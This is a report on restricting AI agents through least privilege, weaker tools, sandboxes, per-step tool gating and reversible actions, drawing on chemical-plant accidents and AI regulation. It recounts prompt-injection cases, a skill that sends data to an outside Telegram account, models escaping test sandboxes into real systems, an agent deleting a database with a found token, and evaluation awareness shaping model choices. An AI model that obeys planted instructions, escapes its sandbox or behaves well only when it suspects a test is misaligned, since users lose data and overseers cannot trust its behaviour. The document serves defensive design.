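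Each unnecessary question also makes the necessary ones easier to miss. If the invoice agent makes 200 payments a day, it should probably ask the clerk only about new bank accounts and unusually large amounts. The other payments could go out under a daily spending cap, so that the clerk's attention isn't the only protection against mistakes the agent misses.

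## Restricting what an agent can do

An agent's action space is the set of actions that its tools and permissions make possible. A company can make that set smaller, and then nobody has to approve or interrupt the actions it has removed. The usual guide is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out for computer systems in 1975. Under this principle, a program should have only the authority it needs for its job.

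Organisations often ignore the principle of least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

### Four kinds of restriction

A company can withhold a tool from an agent altogether, or supply a weaker version that can, for example, read files but not change them, make only small payments, or write drafts but not send them. It can run the agent in a sandbox, a part of a computer or network where the agent can act freely but can't reach anything outside. It can also check each action the agent requests and refuse some of them.

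| Restriction | Counterpart in a chemical plant | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | Inherent measure that removes the hazard | Another tool has the same effect, or someone adds the tool back |
| Weaker tool | Moderation | Many small actions add up |
| Sandbox | Passive safeguard, like a vessel wall | The wall has a gap |
| Check on each action | Active safeguard if a program checks, procedural if a person does | The checker misjudges an action |

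How to classify a weaker tool depends on what makes it weak. A bank account that holds only $500 can't lose more than that. A payment tool that compares each amount with a $500 cap is more like the strong robot arm with a limiting device. Read-only access to a mailbox also relies on a check, because the mail server must block any attempt to change it. But the server only looks up a permission, without judging what the agent is trying to do, and the agent normally can't alter the server.

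### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing tool

The company could instead let the agent keep its tool for sending email and write "never send email" in its instructions. That is a procedural safeguard, and the model is in the role of the plant operator. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, points out that a model processes its safety instructions and an attacker's text through the same mechanism, which has no built-in way to mark either as trusted. Fokou cites a reported case in which one malicious sentence in a supplier's invoice led a large company's AI assistant to forward the client database to an outside server.

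Instructing an agent not to misuse a tool only makes misuse less likely, and an attacker can keep trying. If the agent obeys one malicious email in 1,000, an attacker who sends 1,000 of them has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the agent has no tool for sending email, an attacker cannot get it to use one, however the message is worded.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, make the same argument and add that the software around the model has to reject any call to a tool that isn't currently allowed. If the company only removes the tool's description from what the model reads, an agent that guesses the tool's name might still be able to use it.

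Training a model to resist planted instructions can backfire. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes attacks on a model trained this way. One planted request told the model to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by deleting a particular user. The original model refused, but the trained version complied with 78% of these attacks because they didn't contain the wording it had learned to treat as suspicious.

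Li and Zhao conclude that nobody can train safe action into a model's weights. They argue that the harm comes from using more authority than the user granted, and that the text the model reads doesn't show how much the user granted. This seems too strong, since a request to summarise a message fairly clearly implies no permission to delete it. But the argument is a good reason to enforce the limits outside the model as well.

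### An email assistant with less and less access

Suppose a manager uses an AI assistant to sort and answer email. The company first gives it full access, then reduces that access in steps.

| Access | What the assistant can no longer do | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | – | It can leak any message, write to anyone in the manager's name and destroy records |
| No deleting or changing settings | Destroy messages or set up automatic forwarding | It can still leak messages and write to anyone |
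| Sending only to colleagues, at most 20 messages a day | Write to outsiders or send mass mailings | It can mislead colleagues or send private information to the wrong one |
| Drafts only | Send anything | The manager may send a bad draft or act on a misleading summary |

Draft-only access prevents the fastest and most widespread harm, but a person can still do harm by acting on the assistant's text. For example, a fraudster might write from an address that resembles a supplier's and give new bank details. The assistant summarises this as a routine change and drafts a note asking the accounts department to update its records. The manager might have noticed the odd address in the original message, but reads only the summary and sends the note. The company loses as much as if the assistant had sent the note itself.

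A draft could also include a confidential figure from another conversation, and a summary could leave out an urgent complaint. The company can reduce these risks by having ordinary software show the original sender's address and the draft's recipients, so the manager doesn't have to rely on the assistant's account of them.

The mail service also has to support the restriction. If it has a single permission for both drafting and sending, the company needs its own program between the assistant and the mailbox to enforce the restriction.

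### Showing a tool only when a task needs it

Some jobs require sending, so a permanent ban is too strict for them. Iyer and Babu propose changing which tools are available at every step. Someone first labels each tool with the information it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. A program then looks for the best route from the current situation to the user's goal and offers the model only the next tool on that route. A risky tool stays unavailable until a trusted source has confirmed the authorisation.

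If the user wants a summary of an email from Dana, the agent never gets the tool for sending email. It gets that tool if the user wants to reply, once the system has confirmed the recipient.

Iyer and Babu tested this with 100 simulated tools for email, files and calendars, 26 of which could change something. They wrote 80 tasks in which a risky tool looked useful before the agent had authorisation for it, and attacked each task with three differently worded planted instructions. Their first test agent was a simple program that obeyed a planted instruction whenever the necessary tool was available. The attacks succeeded every time when the agent had all the tools, 75% of the time when it had every tool that could run at that step, and 25% of the time when it had only the next useful tool. When risky tools also required authorisation, no attack succeeded.

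Seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon gave the same last two results, 25% without the authorisation rule and zero with it. They probably matched because of the test's design, since 25% is the share of tasks in which the researchers had built in a dangerous shortcut, and their software forced the models to pick a tool where it could. The test shows that the gate works as designed, but it is little evidence of the models' judgement. The researchers haven't yet tried the method on a set of attacks made by anyone else.

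The method can also block legitimate work, and a lower penalty for high-risk tools can block more of it. The program picks the route with the lowest score, counting 1 for each step and adding 4λ for a high-risk tool, where λ is a number the company chooses. Suppose a one-step shortcut uses a high-risk tool and a low-risk route takes four steps. With λ at 0.5, the shortcut scores 3 and the longer route scores 4, so the program picks the shortcut and the agent gets stuck because it has no authorisation for that tool. With λ at 2, the shortcut scores 9, so the program picks the longer route. In the tests, the lower setting blocked half of the tasks that required authorisation, while the higher one blocked none. The models used about 17% more tokens than without the authorisation rule.

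Once the gate allows an action, it provides little further protection. For example, if the user has authorised a reply to Dana, a planted instruction could still change what the reply says. The authorisation also has to come from the user or a reliable system check. When the researchers let planted text forge it, the attacks again succeeded 25% of the time.

### Skills that do more than the user asked

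An agent can also gain unnecessary abilities from other people's software. A skill is a package of instructions, and often programs, that an agent can load for a particular kind of job. Many people publish skills in online marketplaces. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes one that records hours of focused work and graphs them in a report. The skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with the computer's network settings and traces of its command history.

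SkillScope is a system for finding over-privileged actions in agent skills. It counts an action as over-privileged if it is of a sensitive type and either the user's request didn't authorise it or the task works without it. SkillScope maps a skill's instructions and code to pick out suspicious actions, then generates tasks a user might request and runs them without the suspicious action. It classified 6,590 of 68,312 skills as over-privileged, or nearly 10%. Some of these are probably mistakes, since SkillScope was accurate but not perfect on 200 hand-labelled skills.

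SkillScope keeps actions that a user might want, such as sending a report to an outside account, but rewrites the skill so that they run only when the task calls for them. In a test of these repairs, the number of skills that showed over-privileged behaviour fell from 95 to 13, and the number of over-privileged actions fell by about 89%, to 31. All the legitimate tasks in the test still worked. A company that installed one of the remaining 13 skills could still lose its passwords.

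### Measuring excess authority

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, offer a way to measure how far an agent exceeds what a task needs:

excess authority = max(authority used − authority needed, 0)

They calculate this separately for six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting a wide area and making lasting changes. Each has a value from 0 to 1. Suppose the email assistant has to save one draft, which needs 0.4 for changing data and nothing for reaching outside systems. Instead, it saves no draft and forwards the message to a stranger, which counts as 0.7 for reaching outside systems. The differences are −0.4 and 0.7. Adding them would let the unwritten draft partly cancel out the leak, so they set negative values to zero, which keeps the excess at 0.7.

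For each kind of authority, the measure uses the highest level the agent reached, including in attempts the software blocked. It can therefore detect a bad attempt that did no damage. But a thousand unnecessary messages may get the same value as one, so a company would still need to count them.

Tu and Tu used the measure to train a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 1,500 tasks. They tested it on 500 other tasks, in 2,896 total runs. Before training, the model completed the task but used excess authority in 4.56% of runs, and afterwards in 0.79%. It also completed more tasks safely, so it hadn't just become less active.

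This suggests that a model can learn some restraint, contrary to Li and Zhao's strongest claim. But the restraint didn't transfer well to an outside test that offers a weaker and a stronger tool for the same job. The model chose needlessly strong tools about 45% of the time both before and after the training, and further training on similar tasks reduced this to 38%. The main results come from the best of three training runs. Tu and Tu say that training can't replace permission checks and sandboxes.

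### Undoing an action

A company that can't prevent every harmful action can try to make more of them reversible. In Fokou's design, the model that plans the work can't carry out any action itself. A separate process checks each request, saves a copy of whatever a destructive action would change, and then carries the action out. If the check missed something, the company can restore the copy.

Fokou sent 280 harmful test requests straight to the checker, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The checker blocked 277 of them (98.9%) without blocking any harmless requests. A stricter setting blocked all 280. An attacker may still find harmful requests that the test didn't include, and the saved copies are there for such cases.

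Restoring a backup only undoes changes to systems the company controls. The recipient of an email may already have read it and acted on it before the company sends a correction, and a correction can't undo the disclosure of a trade secret. A bank may be able to recover a payment, but only if the recipient hasn't moved the money. Even inside the company, restoring yesterday's database discards the good changes people have made since then, and someone has to notice the problem while the backup still exists.

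Reading is also hard to undo. Parkinson and colleagues point out that information stays in an agent's context after the agent loses access to the source. They propose that an agent never combine untrusted content, private data and a way to affect the outside world within a single session. An email assistant has the first two as soon as it opens the inbox, so the rule would stop it from sending anything until the session ended and the system had cleared its context. This is a strong argument for draft-only access. It also shows a weakness in ranking tools one at a time, as Iyer and Babu do. Their scheme rates reading as low risk even when the agent later leaks the secrets it read, and they acknowledge that the ranking doesn't capture dangerous combinations.

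### When one tool can do almost anything

No list of permitted actions covers everything an agent can do if it has a general tool such as a command line. Taking away its tool for deleting files makes little difference if it can type a command that deletes them. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database with an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

Checking an agent's commands is difficult because many different commands can have the same effect. Tu and Tu cite two tests of the automatic permission checker in Anthropic's Claude Code. In Anthropic's test, the checker missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In a test by outside researchers, it missed as many as 81%, and about 37% of the actions were of kinds it didn't check at all. For instance, an agent can sometimes edit a file to make the same change that a command would.

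The objection is right about lists of commands, but a company can also limit what the commands can reach. If the sandbox contains a copy of one project, no passwords and no network connection, the worst deletion command destroys only the copy. Keeping valuable things out of the agent's reach resembles Kletz's advice to keep smaller amounts of dangerous material in the plant. An email assistant doesn't need a command line, so the company can leave the command line out. A coding agent usually needs one, so its safety depends heavily on the sandbox.

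### When a sandbox leaks

Sandboxes sometimes fail. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

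Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration mistake, the test environment was connected to the internet from the start.

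The gap was also hard to notice. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious, so such incidents seem to be rare. Still, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", partly because of these incidents.

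Anthropic also tests how models behave when it weakens a sandbox on purpose. Pogorelec (2026) reports the results from November in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Few organisations have access to Mythos, but the result also matters for the widely available Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

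The drop from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement in the model's behavior, but it doesn't make any sandbox stronger. At 3.1%, a model would still cross the boundary about 31 times in 1,000 similar situations. The rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower, since Anthropic designed these scenarios as tests.

Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's behavioural audits of the model, awareness of being in a test appeared to affect one of its choices, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These audits were separate from the sandbox test, so they don't show how much of the improvement in that test came from such awareness. A company should therefore build a sandbox as if the agent will try to leave, and treat the model's restraint as extra protection.

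### What narrow access costs

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the drawback of narrow access with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. One common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, and lets it use them on every project its user can reach. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project. A narrower token would have prevented a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public project led an agent to publish its user's private code. But the user's next task might be to repair a program, which requires permission to change it, and the task after that might involve another project. Many people therefore grant broad access once and leave it in place.

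Models also tend to choose the broader tool. Li and Zhao attribute this partly to tool design, since narrow tools often require details, such as a folder or account name, that broad tools don't. Tool designers could help by making the narrow version at least as easy to use.

Parkinson and colleagues propose an arrangement in which an agent starts with little access and borrows more for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Each loan uses up a budget that slowly refills. The price depends on how powerful the access is and how close the session is to a forbidden combination. For the rule about untrusted content, private data and outside effects, the price is multiplied by

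1 ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination already present)

The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are. The system always refuses the third, however much budget is left. Nobody has yet tested this proposal, and a model may not care about saving its budget, so the system that issues the access has to enforce the limits.

Restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness more when its work is varied. The invoice agent does nearly the same job every day, so it can work with a short, fixed list of tools. A general assistant loses more usefulness, so a company may reasonably give it broader access if it works in a good sandbox.

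### Restricted access and the four questions

If every alarm and reviewer fails, removing or weakening an agent's tools reduces the worst possible outcome more than most other operating limits do. For example, an assistant that can't send email can't leak a mailbox by email. A sandbox gives similar protection only as long as the agent can't get out of it, and a check on each action gives no protection once the check has failed.

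Withholding a tool from an agent works without any need to detect misuse, and enforcing a read-only permission takes only a simple lookup. Checking whether a particular message is fraudulent requires judgement, so it is the least dependable of these restrictions.

An administrator can usually restore an agent's tools or widen its permissions within minutes. A restriction is harder to lift if the service the agent uses, such as a bank or mail service, enforces it and someone other than the administrator has to approve the change. An agent that can use a command line may also find a password that restores access the company removed.

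Restricting access can create other hazards. Staff may make mistakes copying information by hand between the assistant and another system, or they may get tired of the restrictions and connect an unapproved assistant with full access to their email. An agent that defends a network may still need the power to disconnect computers.

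## Who can lift a limit, and what follows

Most limits on AI agents are settings that someone can change, so it matters who can lift them and what happens afterwards. Two chemical accidents are useful comparisons. The plant at Bhopal stopped storing a dangerous liquid under mild conditions but still kept the liquid. At a British dye factory, operators made a reactor too cool, which left more material to react later.

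### Bhopal without refrigeration

Union Carbide's pesticide plant at Bhopal stored methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding 41 tonnes of the chemical. The liquid overheated, and vapour escaped over the city. *Oscillatory thermal instability and the Bhopal disaster* (Ball, 2010) puts the immediate death toll at more than 3,000, with tens of thousands more people later dying or losing their health.

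Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985) summarises the company's own investigation. The plant normally kept the MIC at about 0°C by pumping it through coolers. The plant shut down the refrigeration in June 1984, and the liquid was at about 15 to 20°C until the accident. Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, always kept its MIC at or below 5°C.

The reason for the shutdown is less clear than the date. The National Research Council says the refrigeration had been moved to another area of the plant. According to the engineering magazine JPT, the pesticide cost four times as much to make at Bhopal as in the United States, and the company had decided to close the plant, which was using up its last batch of MIC. Saving money is therefore a plausible motive.

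Union Carbide accepted that the cold would have helped. Jayaprakash, in *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, quotes its report as saying that a lower temperature would have slowed the reaction and "considerably extended the time available for corrective action". Ball's data give a rough idea of how much. The rate of a reaction varies with temperature as

rate ∝ e<sup>−*E*/*RT*</sup>

where *T* is the absolute temperature, *R* is the gas constant and *E* is the activation energy, about 64 kilojoules per mole for MIC and water. By this formula, the reaction started about four to seven times as fast at 15 to 20°C as it would have at 0°C.

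Ball also modelled the tank's stability and found that it is stable at 13°C, but that above 17°C its temperature rises out of control. Ball puts the tank at 12 to 14°C before the accident, just inside the stable range, whereas the company's figure of 15 to 20°C extends above and below the 17°C limit. The model is simple, since it treats the part of the tank where water entered as a well-stirred mixture. Cold storage would almost certainly have given the staff more time, but they might not have used it, because they noticed the pressure rising and didn't act.

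The plant had also lost other protection by then. The flare tower, which burned off waste gas, was out of service for maintenance, and the scrubber, which neutralised it, was on standby. Someone had disconnected the tank's temperature alarm instead of resetting it for the warmer liquid. An alarm set for liquid near 0°C would presumably have sounded constantly at 15°C, so lifting the temperature limit was probably part of the reason the alarm was disconnected.

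The National Research Council quotes a definition under which a process is inherently safer only if the reduction in hazard is "permanent and inseparable". Bhopal's refrigeration was neither, and the plant went on making MIC for about four months without it. A limit is easy to lift when everything else keeps working without it, as is the case for most limits on AI agents.

### The reactor that was too cold

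AIChE's *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2018) describes the 1996 dye factory accident. Operators slowly fed nitrosyl sulfuric acid into a reactor at 30 to 40°C, and had made hundreds of batches this way without trouble. This time the batch overheated to almost 50°C, so they stopped the feed, cooled the batch to 25°C and started feeding again.

At 25°C the reaction was too slow to use up the acid as it arrived, so about 30% of it built up unreacted. After the feed ended, the temperature rose beyond what the cooling could control, and the reactor exploded. The top landed about 150 metres away, but nobody was hurt.

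Laboratory studies and simulations suggested that the overcooling might not have caused the explosion without another source of heat, such as steam leaking into the jacket around the reactor. But the unreacted acid made the batch more vulnerable to such a leak.

Engineers estimate the danger from the adiabatic temperature rise, which is how much the mixture would warm if all of the reactant reacted and no heat escaped. If the cooling fails when part of the reactant is still waiting to react, then

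peak temperature = process temperature + unreacted fraction × adiabatic temperature rise

Suppose the adiabatic rise is 122 degrees. At 40°C, with 5% unreacted, the peak is 40 + 0.05 × 122, or about 46°C. If operators cool the reactor to 25°C and the unreacted share rises to 30%, the peak is 25 + 0.30 × 122, or about 62°C. Cooling by 15 degrees lowers the peak only if it raises the unreacted share by less than 15 ÷ 122, or about 12 percentage points. The formula leaves out further reactions that begin once the mixture is hot, which can release more heat.

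The figure of 122 degrees comes from *Thermally safe operation of a cooled semi-batch reactor* (Steensma and Westerterp, 1988), which simulated a reactor with coolant at various temperatures. With coolant at about 41°C, the reaction kept pace with the feed. At about 27°C, nearly all the feed accumulated and then reacted at once, and the temperature peaked close to 149°C (27 + 122). At 22°C or below, the reaction never took off, but the vessel was left full of unreacted material that could still react if something warmed it.

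### What an AI system stores up

A token cap doesn't cause this kind of accumulation. When a run stops at 10 million tokens, the model doesn't store the reasoning it didn't do, so the next run starts no stronger than the last.

A limit can cause work to pile up, however. Suppose the company limits its invoice agent to one payment every two minutes, or 240 in an eight-hour day, and 300 invoices arrive each day. After five working days, 300 invoices are waiting. If a clerk then removes the cap to clear the backlog, and the agent can send a payment every second, all of them go out in five minutes. With the cap, staff who needed an hour to notice a problem could have stopped the agent after 30 payments. This is fairly close to the dye reactor, because a limit that is too tight for the job gives people a reason to remove it when the backlog makes that most dangerous.

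Bhopal is the closer parallel for the model itself, because the ability was there all along and returns as soon as someone raises the cap. AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million takes the leading models from two-hour cyber tasks to 14-hour ones. A company can make that change by editing one number, while its monitoring, approval rules and staff expectations still suit the weaker system. People usually expect a jump in ability from a new model and may test for it, but they may not think of a higher token budget as a new system.

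### Deployment overhang

In its study of how people use agents, Anthropic describes a related gap that it calls a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

It bases this on two measurements. The longest stretches of work by Claude Code grew steadily, and the growth didn't follow the release dates of new models. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times a person intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

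The second measurement is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic released better models during those months, so the results don't show that any one model had unused ability. Claude also judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded. Staff at an AI company may be unusually good at knowing when to leave an agent alone.

Anthropic also mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted about 42 minutes or more. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't comparable. METR's is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the time the agent ran. An agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, so the figures don't show that people use only a seventh of the available autonomy.

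The term also leaves out whether it would be safe to let a model do the work it is capable of. A model that finishes five-hour tasks only half the time may be good enough to draft a report, but not to run a payroll. Part of the overhang is the safety margin that limits are meant to leave. Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls by its customers' agents came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Removing those safeguards would reduce the overhang without making anyone safer.

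Still, the idea is useful as a warning. If people already run agents well below their abilities, harm could grow quickly without any technical advance, because many users change their settings at about the same time. Tests of new models wouldn't detect this, so someone would have to track how people run existing ones. This is one reason Anthropic recommends more monitoring after release.

### Five places to put a limit

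How easily someone can lift a limit depends largely on where it is. In the table, the provider is the company that runs the model on its servers and sells access to it, and the deployer is the company that sets up an agent for a particular job. The times are approximate.

| Where the limit is | Who can undo it | How quickly | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anyone who has the weights and can retrain the model | Hours to months, depending on the method | Outsiders can start retraining immediately |
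| Hardware | The owner of the computers, or whoever holds the key to a locked chip | Weeks to buy faster machines, minutes to rent them | Others can run the model on different hardware |
| Provider's servers | The provider | Minutes, for all customers at once | Others can run the model elsewhere |
| Deployer's software | The deployer's administrators | Minutes | The limit still applies to the deployer's own agent |
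| User's settings | The user | Seconds | The limit still applies until the user changes it |

Only a limit set in training stays with the model wherever it runs, and how hard it is to remove depends on the method. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove is filtering dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Other safeguards are relatively easy to remove once outsiders have the weights.

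A hardware limit can be the closest equivalent to weak motors in a robot arm. If an agent runs on a slow computer with no network connection, nobody can speed it up by changing a setting. But most companies rent their computers, and in that case the limit is an account setting that an administrator can change.

Customers cannot lift a limit enforced on the provider's servers, and neither can an agent that has taken over a customer's computer. But the provider can change the limit for every customer with a single decision, and a customer can move to another provider with looser limits.

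Deployers' limits are easier to lift, but deployers know the job. A provider can't tell whether $500 is a sensible limit for an invoice agent, so the deployer should choose the number, even if the bank enforces it. Limits in the user's own settings are the weakest, as the steady rise in automatic approvals among Claude Code users suggests.

### Public weights

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, and Bengio and colleagues describe the release as irreversible. They report estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones, depending on the ability. If that gap holds, a limit enforced on a provider's servers keeps an ability from determined outsiders for perhaps 3 to 12 months, until they can get a similar one from an open model without the limit.

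The ability to lift limits on an open model matters much more for misuse than for accidents. A criminal who downloads a model will not cap its token use, but a company that runs one as its invoice agent has good reason to. The cap works as well as it would on a closed model, and it may be easier to enforce because the company controls all the software that runs the model.

The program around the model can be public too. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, normally runs on the user's own machine with all of the user's permissions. Bengio and colleagues cite a warning from Huawei Cloud that an attacker who takes over the agent gets full control of the machine. Developers of such programs can recommend limits and set cautious defaults, but whoever installs the program decides what it can access.

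### The pressure to raise limits

The benefits of lifting a limit are usually easier to see than the risks. If a clerk spends one minute approving each of 200 payments a day, the company saves more than three hours a day as soon as it drops the approvals. Keeping them prevents fraud, but nobody notices a fraud that didn't happen. The refrigeration at Bhopal may have looked like a pure cost for the same reason, because the plant ran without it for months before water got into the tank.

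Providers also have reasons to loosen limits, since they compete on what their agents can do and how fast. Anthropic offers a mode that makes Opus 4.6 write its output 2.5 times as fast, and in August 2026 it stopped having Claude Code ask about each action by default. Both changes reduce waiting. Neither is reckless in itself, because faster output doesn't change what a model can do and the approvals were catching few dangerous commands. Users are also in a hurry, and Huawei Cloud's advice on OpenClaw includes a warning not to grant permissions with one click just to save time.

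After an accident, people tend to add limits rather than lift them. Railway, for example, extended its 48-hour deletion window to its API only after the PocketOS agent had deleted a customer's database. These limits tend to work well against similar accidents but less well against others, and people may loosen them once the accident is forgotten.

To deal with this, chemical companies review changes to a plant before making them, a practice they call management of change. A company could review an increase in an agent's limit the same way. The review would check whether alarms and monitors still work at the new setting, a check the people at Bhopal didn't make for the temperature alarm. The company would also clear any backlog at the old rate before raising the limit, and then raise it in steps. Someone other than the person whose work the limit slows down should approve the increase.

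Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest that when the model behind an agent changes, for example through further training, its developer should announce the change and the deployer should reconfirm the agent's credentials. It would be sensible to extend this to large increases in token budgets, since these can also change an agent's abilities.

### Guidance on agents

Governments have begun to recommend some of these limits for agents, mostly in voluntary guidance. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent under the principle of least privilege, and organisations to give agents identities so that people can track what each agent does and who is accountable for it. China's industry ministry recommends that agents never use administrator privileges.

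The Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write, lists ten principles for managing agents and puts least privilege first. It divides the work according to who controls what:

- Agent developers match permissions to the current task, check each tool call before it runs and set rate limits.
- Deployers fit the permissions to their own setting and decide which actions need fresh authorisation.
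- Cloud platforms supply the isolated environments in which agents run.

Whoever controls the finished product is responsible for keeping the agent isolated. This division of responsibility seems right, though each party could assume that another has set the limit that matters.

The Consensus recommends throttling, or limiting how fast an agent acts, as a way to reveal the agent's attempts to gain more privileges. It says little about using throttling to reduce the damage an agent can do before anyone responds. A limit of one payment every two minutes, for example, reduces that damage whether or not it reveals anything.

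Deployers should decide how much autonomy to grant an agent and under what conditions to raise or lower it. Agents should have off-switches that they can't tamper with, and irreversible or very consequential actions should require approval. Bengio and colleagues describe the findings as exploratory and say that least privilege is not yet an enforceable rule.

### The EU AI Act

Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, sets an order for risk measures that an engineer like Hendershot would recognise. Providers of high-risk AI systems must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. They must then add controls for the risks they can't eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

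The article doesn't specify where an operating limit belongs in this order. A provider might call a token cap part of the design, since the system comes with it. But if the customer can change the cap, it is more like a control. If such a cap counted as design, a provider could meet the first duty with a setting that its customers will soon switch off.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in a way that suits the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to stop the system. They should also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its recommendations. The article doesn't set a maximum level of autonomy or generally require anyone to approve each action.

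Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules to require a particular form of oversight, such as human approval of every action, because this could slow people down without making them safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but the evidence on tired reviewers supports its argument. A rule could instead require a result, such as a limit on how much harm an agent can do before someone responds, and leave the method to the company.

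The duties in both articles apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. An agent that pays a company's invoices would probably not count. Under the Act's original timetable, most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

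### Caps on compute by law

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes much broader limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He calls for legal caps of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running one. The caps are meant to prevent anyone from building AI that could escape human control, while leaving room for useful tools.

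An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so about 100,000 of these chips at full speed would reach the cap on running a model. At that rate, a training run would reach the training cap in about 116 days.

The cap on running would hardly affect a single agent. A model needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so one that uses a trillion weights could process about 50 million tokens per second under the cap. At that rate, it would use up the largest budget in AISI's tests, 100 million tokens, in two seconds. The cap would limit a very large number of copies working together, but only if the law counted them as one system, and a developer would have a strong incentive to argue that they were separate.

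Like any fixed cap, the training cap would weaken as methods improved, so lawmakers would have to keep lowering it. Developers can also make up for less training by using more computation when the model runs. That is a reason to cap both, but the cap on computation at run time would have to be much lower to prevent this for any one agent.

Compute caps would also be hard to enforce. Regulators would need to know who owns large numbers of chips and how they use them, perhaps through locks built into the chips, and other countries would have to agree. But compute is easier to measure than danger, and the caps would apply to developers, who can otherwise lift their own limits.

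### The US bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, a hundredth of Aguirre's cap, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would end once a new government department had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

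The bill would ban more than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) reports that it lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, and that a system with even one of them would be illegal. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Stan adds that a summary of the bill treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

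None of these is a level of autonomy or a speed of action. The first trait mentions accelerating research, not the system's own actions. Reason names only two of the six traits, and both concern what a system can do, regardless of how anyone runs it. One of the other four could still concern autonomy or speed.

Reason objects to the bill mainly because of that focus on ability, which would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and automate research, so by their own description the bill would outlaw models already in use.

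The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give little credit for operating limits. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned abilities. A developer therefore probably couldn't comply by running such a system under a token cap, because the cap is easy to change.
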